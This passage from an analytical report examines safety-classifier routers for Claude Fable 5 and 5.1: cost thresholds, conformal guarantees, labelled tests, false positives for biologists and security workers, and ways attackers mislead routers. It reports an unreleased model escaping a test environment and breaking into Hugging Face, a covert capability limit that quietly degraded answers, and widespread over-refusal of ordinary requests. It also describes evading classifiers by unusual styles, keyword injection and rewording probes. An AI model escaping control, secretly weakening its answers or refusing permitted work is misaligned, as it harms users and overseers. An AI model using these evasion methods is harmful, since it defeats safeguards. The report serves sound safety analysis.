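Ling and Sheng (2008) point out in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* that the rule needs accurate probabilities, which some classifiers don't produce. Elkan also shows how to correct a score when harmful requests are rarer in use than in training. For example, a classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples might give a request a 99% chance of being harmful. If only 1 in 10,000 requests in use is harmful, the true chance is about 1%.

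Ling and Sheng describe a simpler alternative, which is to try different thresholds on labelled data and keep the one with the lowest total cost. This needs only a reliable ranking of requests from least to most suspicious. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold in much the same way, giving the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the miss rate. If 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful, one missed attack still counts about 1,000 times as much as one false flag, because the weights apply to rates and harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. The weighting is therefore not the opposite of Anthropic's priorities, though it looks that way.

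They also tried giving misses a fifth of that weight. For the probe they selected for further experiments, false positives on ordinary coding requests fell from 0.7% to 0.21%, while missed attacks among short requests rose from 8.6% to 16.7%. The probe design and training data were the same, so most of the difference comes from their choice of how heavily to weight misses against false positives.

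### When two people send the same text

A better classifier can improve this trade-off only if harmful requests differ in some way from harmless ones. If an honest security tester and a thief send the same text, a router that has only the text to go on must treat both requests alike. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues that safety systems make some arbitrary choices because they lack information about who is asking and why. As a result, they both refuse legitimate requests and allow harmful ones.

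The size of the problem depends on how much traffic is ambiguous in this way. In the example with a million requests, suppose 20 of the 100 harmful requests are worded identically to 10,000 requests from honest professionals. A perfect text classifier could catch the other 80 harmful requests without a single false positive. To reach 95% recall, it would have to catch 15 of the remaining 20. If the harmful requests are spread evenly among the honest ones, that means flagging about 7,500 honest requests as well. More training data or a larger classifier wouldn't help. Flagging a random half of these requests wouldn't help either, since it would catch half the attackers and block half the professionals.

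Each ambiguous request in this example has about a 0.2% chance of being harmful. Given the harm the previous section assigns to each outcome, the developer should let all of these requests through if the only alternative is refusal, and divert them all if fallback is available. Both policies treat honest professionals and attackers the same way.

The limit applies to whatever the router reads, which can be more than the latest message. Earlier messages may help distinguish two people who ask the same question, as may information about who they are if the developer has vetted them. But an attacker can write a convincing message history.

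### A router with a mathematical guarantee

Some recent routers come with a proof that their error rate will stay below a chosen limit. *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin and Bauer, 2026), an ACL student workshop paper, describes one that chooses between a cheap model, Mixtral-8x7B, and an expensive one, GPT-4. The paper adapts its method from *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin, Khider and Bauer, 2026). Sending a question to the cheap model counts as unsafe only if the cheap model gets it wrong and the expensive one would have got it right, so "safety" here has nothing to do with harmful requests.

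The router works in three steps:

1. A text-embedding model turns each question into a list of numbers, and a simple statistical model uses them to estimate the probability that the cheap model is safe.
2. The researchers take a separate set of questions with known outcomes. For each possible threshold, they count how many questions would go to the cheap model and how many of those would be unsafe. From these counts they calculate an upper limit on the true unsafe rate, allowing for bad luck in the sample.
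3. They choose the lowest threshold whose upper limit is within the rate they are willing to tolerate. If no threshold qualifies, every question goes to the expensive model.

The true unsafe rate among questions sent to the cheap model stays within the tolerated rate with at least 90% probability over the choice of sample. This guarantee holds even if the probability estimates in the first step are poor, but the router then sends fewer questions to the cheap model.

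The researchers tested the router on school math problems (GSM8K) and questions from many academic subjects (MMLU). They compared it with the usual practice of picking the threshold that works on a validation set, without allowing for sampling error.

| Test | Tolerated unsafe rate | Method | Share sent to cheap model | Actual unsafe rate | Cost saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 30% | Guaranteed | 36.7% | 28.0% | 35% |
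| GSM8K | 30% | Usual practice | 59.6% | 31.7% | 58% |
| MMLU | 20% | Guaranteed | 90.3% | 19.1% | 87% |
| MMLU | 20% | Usual practice | 92.6% | 19.6% | 90% |

The 31.7% figure, which Uddin and Bauer treat as their key finding because it exceeds the limit, is weak evidence. It comes from a single split of the data, in which the usual method sent roughly 670 questions to the cheap model. Chance alone could easily produce an excess of 1.7 percentage points in a sample of that size. The proof is a stronger argument for the method.

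The tolerated rates are also far higher than anyone would accept for weapons questions. Statistical tests could support a much stricter limit, and testing recall takes surprisingly little data. If a router caught all 45 harmful requests in a random sample, the same calculation would show with 90% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of such requests.

The words "such requests" limit the guarantee, because the proof assumes exchangeability. This roughly means that future requests come from the same source as the calibration set, so that nobody could tell the two apart by their order. Uddin and Bauer acknowledge that this assumption may fail if the mix of questions changes after calibration. *Taming Variability* (2025), which offers similar guarantees for language model output, also lists changing prompts as an unsolved problem.

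The mix of requests can change even when nobody is trying to deceive the router. One probe that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of attacks in very long prompts. A guarantee calibrated on the short prompts would not have covered the long ones.

An attacker deliberately changes the mix of requests. Suppose a router misses 2% of the harmful requests in its calibration set, all of them written in an unusual style. An attacker who discovers that style can use it every time, and the router may then miss nearly everything he sends. The proof would still be correct, but its assumption would no longer hold. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average over all requests. Uddin and Bauer note that some groups of questions may have error rates above the limit, and an attacker would look for those groups.

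One suggested way to handle changes over time is adaptive conformal inference, which keeps adjusting the threshold based on feedback about how often the system has been wrong. A cost router can often get that feedback by checking its answers, but a risk router seldom gets feedback on its misses.

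## Tests on labelled requests

Researchers can measure a router's misses directly by testing it on requests already labelled as harmful or harmless. The meaning of the result depends on where the requests came from and who labelled them.

### Fable 5.1 on harmful and defensive requests

Claude Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, has the same two-stage design for cybersecurity. In the model's September 2026 system card, Anthropic reports three labelled tests of the classifiers. The results below apply only to 5.1. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the newer model's cybersecurity and biology safeguards as strong.

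| Test | Source of the examples | Who labelled them | Result for Fable 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests | Anthropic doesn't say | Anthropic doesn't say | Classifiers "fully saturate" the test |
| Searching source code for flaws | Real traffic picked out by Anthropic's monitoring probes | A language model | Fewer blocks than Fable 5, about as many as Opus 5 |
| Defensive coding | Real traffic to Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | A language model | Significantly fewer blocks than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 |

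The harmful requests cover the two classes that Fable 5.1 should block for the general public, prohibited use and high-risk dual use. "Saturate" means the classifiers caught essentially everything, so the test can't measure further improvement.

A perfect score is stronger evidence when the test has more examples. To show with 90% confidence that a classifier misses fewer than 0.1% of harmful requests, a test would need about 2,300 harmful examples, and the classifier would have to catch them all. Anthropic reports recall for all categories together, but the same calculation applies to each category separately. If a category had only five examples and the classifier caught them all, its true recall there could still be as low as 63% at the same confidence level.

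A classifier's score also depends on how hard the test examples are. If they came from the same collection as the training data, the classifiers had already been trained on similar examples. An extreme case is the classifier that Anthropic trained specifically to block the Amazon researchers' method. Its high score against that method is good evidence that Anthropic fixed that vulnerability, but it doesn't help much in estimating how many others remain.

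Earlier tests of Fable 5 also produced scores at or near the maximum. The Hacker News (2026) describes an internal evaluation in which nobody tried to evade the safeguards and the classifiers stopped all progress on the attack tasks. An outside partner found that Fable 5 did not comply with any harmful single-message requests for attack planning, exploit development or evading defences, even with 30 publicly known jailbreaks. Together with the 407 flags in 410 ExploitBench attempts, these results make it very likely that the router catches openly harmful cybersecurity requests. They can't show which of two good classifiers is better on harder requests.

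A router that flagged everything would also have perfect recall, so the tests on permitted work matter just as much. Fable 5.1 follows Opus 5's rule, which allows searches for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs. Anthropic considers searching compiled programs more typical of attackers. Fable 5 had a stricter rule, so some of the drop in blocks on source code comes from the rule change, and the classifier may not have become better at telling requests apart.

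For compiled programs, Anthropic mentions only that the safeguards on another model, Claude Sonnet 5, failed to catch the full set, which implies that Fable 5.1's safeguards did. But the way Anthropic collected these sessions could hide misses. Suppose 100 sessions contained forbidden searches and the monitoring probes picked out 80 of them. A classifier that flagged all 80 would score 100%, even if it would have missed the other 20. Fable 5.1's classifier could have such hidden misses because its first stage is also a probe, and two probes may well overlook the same sessions.

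The defensive-coding test used real sessions that a language model had classified as purely defensive, such as patching known flaws or responding to an incident. Real sessions are better evidence about false positives than invented prompts, but this selection excludes mixed sessions, like the one in which our user goes from fixing a logout bug to asking for an exploit. Mixed sessions are harder to classify, so the block rate across all legitimate security work is probably higher than in this test.

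### Probes compared with language models

Scores were much lower in an academic comparison of classifiers, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025). The classifiers were meant to detect conversations in which a model's output or actions could have substantial real-world consequences. This category is broader than harmful requests, because it includes a patient's question about a serious illness as well as plans to hurt someone.

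OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the training examples. It generated situations, then wrote messages to fit them in varied tones, lengths and languages. The researchers trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They tested the probes on about 6,500 examples from six existing datasets, which included medical records, mental-health messages, tool use and red-teaming prompts. For comparison, they ran language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters on the same test examples. Some received only written instructions, while others had extra training on GPT-4o's examples.

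The probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91. AUROC is the probability that a classifier gives a random high-stakes example a higher score than a random low-stakes one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes roughly matched medium-sized language models while using about a millionth of the computation.

When McKenzie and colleagues allowed each classifier to flag only 1% of the low-stakes examples, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%. AUROC looks better because it averages over every threshold, including ones that flag 20% or 40% of low-stakes examples. A router that switches models on every flag can't use those thresholds. The researchers conclude that neither the probes nor most of the language models could work alone where false positives directly affect users.

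Combining a probe with a language model usually worked better than using either alone. The researchers sent the examples whose probe scores were closest to the median to a language model, then averaged the two scores. One language model did as well checking 40% of the examples this way as checking all of them. Fable 5's second classifier checks only what the probe flags. In the researchers' tests, the language model also checked examples that the probe scored slightly too low to flag, so it could correct some of the probe's misses.

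This selection rule depends on the mix of examples in the test, though. Half of them were high-stakes, which puts the median score near the boundary between the two classes. Almost every request in real traffic is harmless, so the median request there would be plainly harmless and the rule would send the wrong requests to the language model. An operator would have to choose a different band of scores.

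The researchers also wrote roughly 100 difficult cases by hand, and some of the probe's mistakes depended on single words. It flagged a message about fetching a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not the same message without the word "emergency". Ethical-sounding language, as in "responsible money laundering", could make it miss a harmful request, and so could a harmless request placed first, such as planning a three-day trip to Barcelona.

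The probes improved noticeably when the researchers added as few as 32 labelled examples from the dataset they were testing on. With more examples, the probes outperformed the best language model given only instructions. The result is encouraging for developers who can label some of their own traffic, but it also shows how much a classifier's score can rise when the test resembles its training data.

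### Routers that go by subject

A classifier that reacts to single words may recognise little more than a request's subject. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025) found this problem in routers built to save money. They tested three open-source routers and two commercial ones from Amazon on a benchmark of 3,087 queries. Many of the queries were so easy that a weak model answered them as well as a strong one, so a good cost router should have sent them to the weak model.

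The table gives the share of queries that each router sent to the stronger of its two models.

| Router | Easy programming problems | Simple arithmetic | Writing tasks | Harmful prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open-source, matrix factorisation | 99.8% | 100% | 20% | 4% |
| Open-source, BERT (a small text classifier) | 100% | 98% | 45% | 8% |
| Open-source, language model | 100% | 100% | 55% | 48% |
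| Amazon, choosing between Meta models | 24% | 70% | 75% | 69% |
| Amazon, choosing between Anthropic models | 7% | 64% | 70% | 10% |

The open-source routers sent almost every programming and arithmetic question to the strong model, however easy it was. When the researchers added mathematical or programming keywords to other requests, such as writing and role-play, the route changed in 98% of cases on average. Amazon's routers handled easy programming problems much better but still sent most simple arithmetic to the stronger model.

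Adjusting the threshold didn't solve this. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 cut the share of maths questions going to the strong model from 100% to 0%, but it also sent more requests on other subjects, such as role-play, to the weak model.

For the harmful prompts, Kassem and colleagues used 50 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection for testing safeguards, both as written and with two kinds of jailbreak. The matrix-factorisation router sent nearly all of them to the weak model, Mistral-7B, which complied every time. The strong model, GPT-4o, refused all the unmodified prompts. A language model judged whether each attempt had succeeded.

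Fable 5 also sends harmful requests to a weaker model. If that counts as correct routing, this router had 96% recall. The outcome was bad because the model that received the requests, Mistral-7B, had little training to refuse. By contrast, Opus 4.8, one of Fable 5's fallback models, gave a harmless response to 97.5% of harmful prompts in tests Anthropic reports in the Opus 5 system card. A test that records only where each request went therefore can't measure whether the result was safe.

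Kassem and colleagues kept most of the benchmark close to the routers' training data, so that unfamiliar subjects couldn't explain the failures. They made an exception for the safety and privacy prompts, which earlier evaluations of these routers had left out. Even so, 45 of the 48 harmful prompts that went to Mistral-7B closely resembled training examples. The training data recorded which of two models' answers a person or GPT-4 had preferred. People who asked for something harmful may have preferred a weak model's help to a strong model's refusal, which would have taught the router to send such requests to the weak model.

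### Who decides the right answer

A labelled test assumes that its labels are correct, but another language model often wrote them. McKenzie and colleagues used GPT-4o to label both their training and test examples, and they acknowledge that their probes may have learned only GPT-4o's idea of high stakes. They checked some labels by hand and found that people agreed substantially with GPT-4o, sometimes more than they agreed with each other. The agreement with GPT-4o is reassuring, but the disagreement among people means that no classifier could match every human judge.

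The researchers also removed the hardest cases. GPT-4o rated each example's stakes from 1 to 10, and they dropped every example rated 4 to 7, along with any it rated with low confidence. The probe's 43% recall therefore reflects fairly clear cases, and would probably have been lower with the ambiguous ones included.

Label errors matter most when a classifier's error rate is small. Suppose a test has 100,000 requests labelled harmless, and 100 of them are actually harmful. A perfect classifier would flag those 100 and appear to have a false-positive rate of 0.1%, twice the total share of real traffic that Cunningham and colleagues' final system flagged. Labels this accurate would be unusual. GPT-4 had sorted the conversations in one source of Kassem and colleagues' queries by type of task, and human checkers found it right 89.2% of the time on average.

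Labelling mistakes can also make a classifier look better than it is. If both the classifier and the language model that labels the test requests mistake a disguised attack for a harmless request, the test counts the classifier's decision as correct. This is more likely when the two models come from the same developer or were trained on similar data. Having security professionals label a random sample of sessions, including ones that no probe had flagged, would expose some of these shared errors.

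Labels also go out of date when the policy changes. Many of the biology requests that Fable 5 stopped blocking after the August revision would have been correct flags under the old rules but would be false positives under the new ones.

Updating a test can change a score considerably, even without a new policy. In the Opus 5 system card, Fable 5 gives harmless responses to 98.51% of harmful prompts on Claude.ai. In the Fable 5.1 card, the same model scores 99.54%, so its failure rate appears to have fallen by about two thirds. Anthropic attributes such differences to routine updates of its evaluations. These figures describe the model's own answers, without the classifiers, but updates can also change scores on router tests, so it is safer to compare models within one system card than across two.

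### Telling risk classes apart

Most of these tests measure only whether a classifier can separate harmful requests from harmless ones. A router with several destinations, such as Fable 5's, also has to distinguish between risk classes. In the recall that Anthropic reports for Fable 5.1, a ransomware request counts as caught if the classifiers flag it at all, even if they label it as routine penetration testing.

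This mistake makes no difference for the general public, since Fable 5.1 should block both. It matters if a vetted security tester is allowed to write exploits but not ransomware. The invented numbers below show how a router could sort 100 requests from each of three classes.

| True class | Router says prohibited | Router says high-risk dual use | Router says lower risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
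| Prohibited | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| High-risk dual use | 25 | 75 | 0 |
| Low-risk dual use | 0 | 40 | 60 |

For the general public, the router should block both of the top two classes. It puts all 200 requests from those classes into one or the other, so its recall on this two-way test is 100%. The test doesn't measure how often the router confuses the two classes. For vetted testers, the same router would block a quarter of the permitted high-risk work and let through 30% of the prohibited requests.

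Results for separate subjects are more common. They show how unevenly a model can recognise harm, but not how often it would mistake one kind of harm for another. In the Opus 5 card, Fable 5 without its classifiers or a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) fails on none of the harmful prompts about child safety, 0.7% of those about suicide and self-harm, and 2.1% of those about disordered eating. Its failure rate across all 16 policy areas is 3.1%, so it must do worse in some of the others.

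Anthropic's comparison of source code with compiled programs comes closer, because the activity is the same and only the class differs. But the two classes can be distinguished by the kind of file, which is visible, while many of the boundaries in Anthropic's policy depend on purpose, such as the one between reverse-engineering malware and debugging it. Neither the published Fable 5.1 tests nor the studies by McKenzie and Kassem and their colleagues measure how often a classifier gets such pairs right.

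## False positives in everyday use

Complaints about Fable 5's safeguards began on the day of its release, 9 June 2026. Its first users sent requests about whatever they were working on, whereas labelled tests use requests chosen in advance.

### Who gets the fallbacks

At launch, Anthropic reported from early data that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes both correct and mistaken flags.

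The average fallback rate can be this low even if one group of users can hardly use the model. Suppose biologists account for 2% of a million sessions, and 90% of their sessions fall back, compared with 2% of everyone else's. Then 37,600 sessions fall back in total, or 3.8%, and almost half of those are biologists' sessions. These numbers are invented, but some such pattern was inevitable because Anthropic's policy at launch was for Fable 5 to pass most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also tells users on its help page to expect high fallback rates for cybersecurity, even though the model can assist with routine security tasks.

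The early complaints came largely from these two fields. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) describes a bug report that Fable 5 wouldn't help edit a security architect's CV, and another about laboratory management software. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist, complained that the word "cancer" was enough to cause a flag. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that even Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". These complaints show which subjects caused trouble but not how often, because people whose requests go through don't file bug reports.

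Reports of false positives go out of date quickly. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, a reporter describes asking "What is protein?" the day after the release and getting a fallback. Later that week, the same question got a normal answer. Either Anthropic had changed the classifier, or the classifier gave inconsistent results for the question.

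Each false positive may do more harm when the user works in security. Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, uses the term "safety penalty" for the time defenders lose when a model blocks legitimate work. It gives an example from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, so the company lost time switching to GLM-5.2, an open model with fewer restrictions. Talos doesn't identify the model that refused, so the incident is not evidence about Fable 5's error rate. But it illustrates how much the harm from a false positive depends on the user's situation. A refusal matters more to an incident responder who may have an intruder in the network than to a student who can wait for another answer.

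### A test with 120 academic questions

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unsigned and undated report, breaks down the false positives by subject. The tester took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a set of academic multiple-choice questions. Each question went to Fable 5 in a separate Claude Code session, with an instruction to reply with only the letter of the answer. A script counted the blocks, and Opus 4.8 answered the same questions as a control.

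| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
| --- | --- |
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The safeguards blocked 43 of the 120 questions, or 36%. Opus 4.8 answered all 120, so the blocks must come from something specific to Fable 5. The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about how long the body takes to rebuild phosphocreatine after hard exercise.

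The 36% depends on the choice of subjects. A test with more philosophy and less biology would have given a much lower figure, so the 36% isn't an estimate of what users experienced. The report also emphasises that high-school biology did worse than virology. With 15 questions in each subject, a gap this large would appear about one time in ten if the true rates were equal.

The high-school result on its own is more reliable. If the 15 questions are typical, the classifier was blocking at least 82% of such questions (95% confidence). Anthropic intended roughly this, having launched the model with almost all biology blocked. The test therefore confirms that the policy was broad but gives no evidence that the classifier misapplied it.

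### A fallback after "hello!"

Some users got fallbacks that their own input couldn't explain. The original report is issue 66657 in Claude Code's public GitHub repository, by Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling. In the passage Claburn quotes, Famulare says that almost every session he opened fell back to Opus 4.8 at his first message. In one session, his only input was "hello!", and the agent hadn't yet read any files or used any tools.

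Claude Code sends other material with every request, including a system prompt, tool descriptions and the names of connected servers. Hyrax's *Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026) reports that Famulare saw the problem in six consecutive sessions and concluded that this material was triggering the classifier. One of his servers was named "IHME_Global_Burden_of_Disease_Historic_Projections", which a biology classifier could easily treat as a sign of epidemiological research.

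His explanation fits Anthropic's statement that its checks cover everything the model reads. The 120-question test also supports it. Those sessions ran in Claude Code too, and all 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics got through. Unless Anthropic changed the classifier between the two tests, Claude Code's standard system prompt can't have been enough to cause a flag. The cause was probably something particular to Famulare's setup, most likely the server names. Neither Claburn nor Hyrax reports that anyone checked this by disconnecting the servers and saying hello again.

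If Famulare is right, the classifier was in effect responding to his profession, so rewording a request would not have helped him. A disease modeller with the same servers would have had the same trouble in every session, whatever the task, but this would barely have changed the average across all sessions.

### Lost benchmark scores

Organisations that compare AI models had to decide how to score Fable 5 when it didn't answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports what they did. Some counted Opus 4.8's answer as Fable 5's, since that is what a user of Anthropic's apps would get. Others counted a refusal as a failure, and Vals AI published results using both methods.

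| Test | Tasks refused or diverted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (ten mixed tests) | About 8%, mostly science questions | First place, counting Opus 4.8's answers |
| Vals Index (Vals AI's overall score) | Not given | 75.14% with Opus 4.8's answers, 74.92% with refusals as failures |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), run by Vals AI | Not given | 93.18% with Opus 4.8's answers, 55.56% with refusals as failures |
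| Agents' Last Exam (long agent tasks) | About 35% | 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 did alone, 17.6% on tasks that switched to Opus 4.8 |

The two Vals results show the same problem with averages as the session rate. Counting refusals as failures barely affects Fable 5's result on the overall index, but it moves the model from second place to 94th on the science questions. The difference between the two science scores comes from Opus 4.8's correct answers, so the safeguards must have blocked at least 37.6% of the science questions.

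When requests fell back to Opus 4.8, the score barely dropped, because Opus 4.8 is good at questions of this kind. This supports Anthropic's argument that fallback makes false positives much less of a problem. For developers who haven't set up a fallback, the 55.56% figure is more accurate.

Switching models seems to reduce performance more on long agent tasks. On the tasks in Agents' Last Exam that Fable 5 completed without switching, it scored 22.8%, well ahead of Opus 4.8's 15.8%. The pass rate was lower on the tasks that switched, but these were different tasks, many of them scientific, so the gap could partly reflect their difficulty. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* offers a cleaner comparison, because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the version for vetted users, are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agentic coding, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable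 5.1 scored 55.8%, with Opus 4.8 taking over whenever the cybersecurity safeguards intervened. The safeguards therefore seem to lower the score on a coding test by about five points, even with a capable fallback model.

Vals AI also reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of cybersecurity questions, while the anonymous tester saw no blocks on 15 questions about computer security. The two results are compatible if the classifier reacts to practical tasks but not to textbook knowledge. MMLU tests recall of concepts that people can learn without a powerful model.

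These percentages don't estimate how often ordinary users encounter a fallback, because benchmarks contain many more science and security requests than everyday traffic does. Hyrax repeats a higher figure from another website, 20.9% of trials in a benchmark that Anthropic ran, but doesn't name the benchmark.

Evaluators had trouble finding the fallbacks. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log entry and not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model they had tested. Famulare also described the switch as silent. Anthropic had promised at launch to tell users about every fallback, but this evidently didn't work for everyone in the first days.

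Anthropic's new rule of keeping all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days was another obstacle. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because its secret questions would have been stored. Anthropic kept the data partly to identify and reduce false positives.

### The hidden limit on AI research

The hidden limit on help with developing frontier language models caused more anger than any other safeguard, though few users would ever have triggered it. Anthropic's examples of such work included pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and AI chip design.

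Fable 5 itself would still answer, but its answers would be worse. According to Claburn, Anthropic planned to do this by altering the prompt, applying steering vectors (numbers added to the model's internal activations to shift its behaviour) and fine-tuning a small part of the model. Anthropic expected this to affect 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Researchers found the passage in the system card within hours of the release. Late the next day, Anthropic announced the switch to a visible fallback and promised developers a reason for each refusal.

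Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's explanation for initially hiding the limit. "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust," Anthropic wrote, and making them robust takes time. A person who sees a fallback notice learns that the classifier caught that wording, and can keep rewording until the notice disappears. To withstand this, the classifier must also flag requests that only resemble the forbidden ones, and many of those will be harmless. A hidden limit reveals much less to an attacker, so the developer can aim it more narrowly. Anthropic said it hid the limit to ship quickly with very few false positives. When it reversed the decision, a spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

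The critics mainly argued that the hidden limit undermined trust. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, wrote that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned", according to Understanding AI. A user who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model made an ordinary mistake or weakened the answer on purpose. This doubt applies even to the 99.97% of traffic that the limit doesn't affect. The problem is worse for people who study AI models, because a low score could reflect either the model's ability or the limit. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, thought the policy supported the claim that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly.

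Other critics objected to the restriction whether or not users could see it. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group fast.ai, complained that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else who tried to do the same. Willison welcomed the decision to make the limit visible but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category.

Anthropic was probably right that a hidden limit can be narrower than a visible one, but outsiders could not have checked its claim of very few false positives. The visible limit does not seem to have stayed broad for long. By September 2026, Anthropic listed frontier AI development among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates, along with biology and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training on its outputs), but it gave no figures.

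### Narrowing the biology classifier

Anthropic chose to release Fable 5 with a broad biology classifier and repair it afterwards. It estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the constitution and retraining the classifier, with comments from experts inside and outside the company. The new version cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests and reached the company's own products on 6 August 2026.

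Most of the benefit goes to people with everyday questions about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork, and healthcare workers can also get more help with clinical tasks. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 still isn't usable for professional biology research or drug development, because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design continue to go to Opus 5. In the announcement of Fable 5.1, the company described the 85% figure more narrowly, as a drop in flags on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine.

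Biology fallbacks could drop by 85% without any improvement for researchers. Suppose that of every 100 biology fallbacks before the change, 88 came from everyday questions and 12 from professional research. If the new classifier still flags all 12 research requests but only three of the everyday questions, the total falls from 100 to 15.

The update's effect on missed requests is unclear. Anthropic verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use content, but it published no false-negative rate for either version. Anthropic said the classifier had become better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, and that it had also moved the boundary to let more requests through. Only the second change would normally let more harmful requests through. Without the false-negative rates, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the 85% came from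 each change.

According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, users reported in the weeks before the update that harmless requests had stopped sessions in the middle of a task. Some users noticed little difference at first after the update. Constantin quotes one observer's joke that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

### Fewer interruptions for programmers

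The cybersecurity safeguards took longer to improve, partly because Anthropic had widened what they flag in July, after the Amazon researchers' report. With Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than with the previous cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5, so some of the improvement may just reverse the July change.

Elsewhere in the same announcement, Anthropic describes the change as 60% fewer false positives, which is a different claim. Part of the drop comes from the looser rule on searching source code, and blocks that were correct under the old rule were not false positives.

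Overall, the safeguards on Fable 5.1 are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, according to the Anthropic system card. Anthropic's billing rules suggest that cybersecurity has a higher false-positive rate than biology. To make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive, the company charges for biology, distillation and frontier-development requests that it blocks before any output. It says these categories have the fewest false positives, and it doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at that stage. A user whose biology question is wrongly flagged may therefore have to pay for the refusal.

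Fable 5.2 followed in November. Anthropic states on the model's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, that "many queries" in cybersecurity and biology still go to less capable models. That phrase is too vague to show whether fallbacks have become rarer since Fable 5.1. The 60% and 85% figures don't show this either, because both describe earlier changes.

### Why misses are harder to find

All these repairs began with visible flags. A mistaken flag leaves a record and usually a notice, and the affected user knows the request was harmless and has a reason to complain. Complaints are imperfect evidence, since an attacker can also insist that his work is legitimate, but they are plentiful.

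A missed harmful request produces no notice and no complaint. The developer could look for misses by reviewing stored traffic, but there is too much of it. In the earlier example, the router handles a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and misses five. In a random sample of 100 flagged requests, about 99 would be false positives. A random sample of 10,000 requests that the router let through would have about a 95% chance of containing no misses. To have a 95% chance of finding even one, reviewers would need to read about 450,000 requests.

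A dangerous request disguised well enough to pass the classifier may well also fool a reviewer who reads it quickly. Reviewers can do better by searching for suspicious patterns across many requests, which is another reason Anthropic gives for keeping traffic for 30 days. But this finds mainly the kinds of misuse they already have in mind.

The developer therefore hears about false positives far more often than misses. Thousands of annoyed customers push it towards flagging less. A miss may come to light only if an outside researcher reports it, as happened with Amazon's, or after somebody has used the answer to cause harm. To measure recall, the developer has to know in advance which requests are harmful, which means writing them itself or paying people to attack the router.

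## Deliberate attempts to mislead the router

A router gives attackers a second target. With a single guarded model, an attacker has to persuade that model to give a harmful answer. If a router decides which model answers, getting the request misclassified may be enough. The router may also be easier to fool than the main model, because developers make it much smaller so that it can check every request with little compute.

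How much an attacker gains by misleading the router depends on what other safeguards remain. In Fable 5, a request that gets past the classifiers still reaches a model trained to refuse harmful requests. That training seems to be weak protection by itself, at least for cybersecurity. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6, an older model with no classifiers to block cybersecurity requests, against an automated attacker, the attacker completed most of its hacking tasks. Fable 5's protection against skilled attackers therefore depends largely on the router.

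### Steering requests to another model

Cost routers provide the clearest measurements of what an attacker gains from a wrong routing decision. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of attack. In cost escalation, an attacker tampers with other people's easy requests so that the router sends them to the expensive model, which wastes money. In quality hijacking, the attacker causes hard requests to go to the cheap model, which makes the answers worse. In a safety bypass, a malicious user steers their own harmful request to the less well-guarded model.

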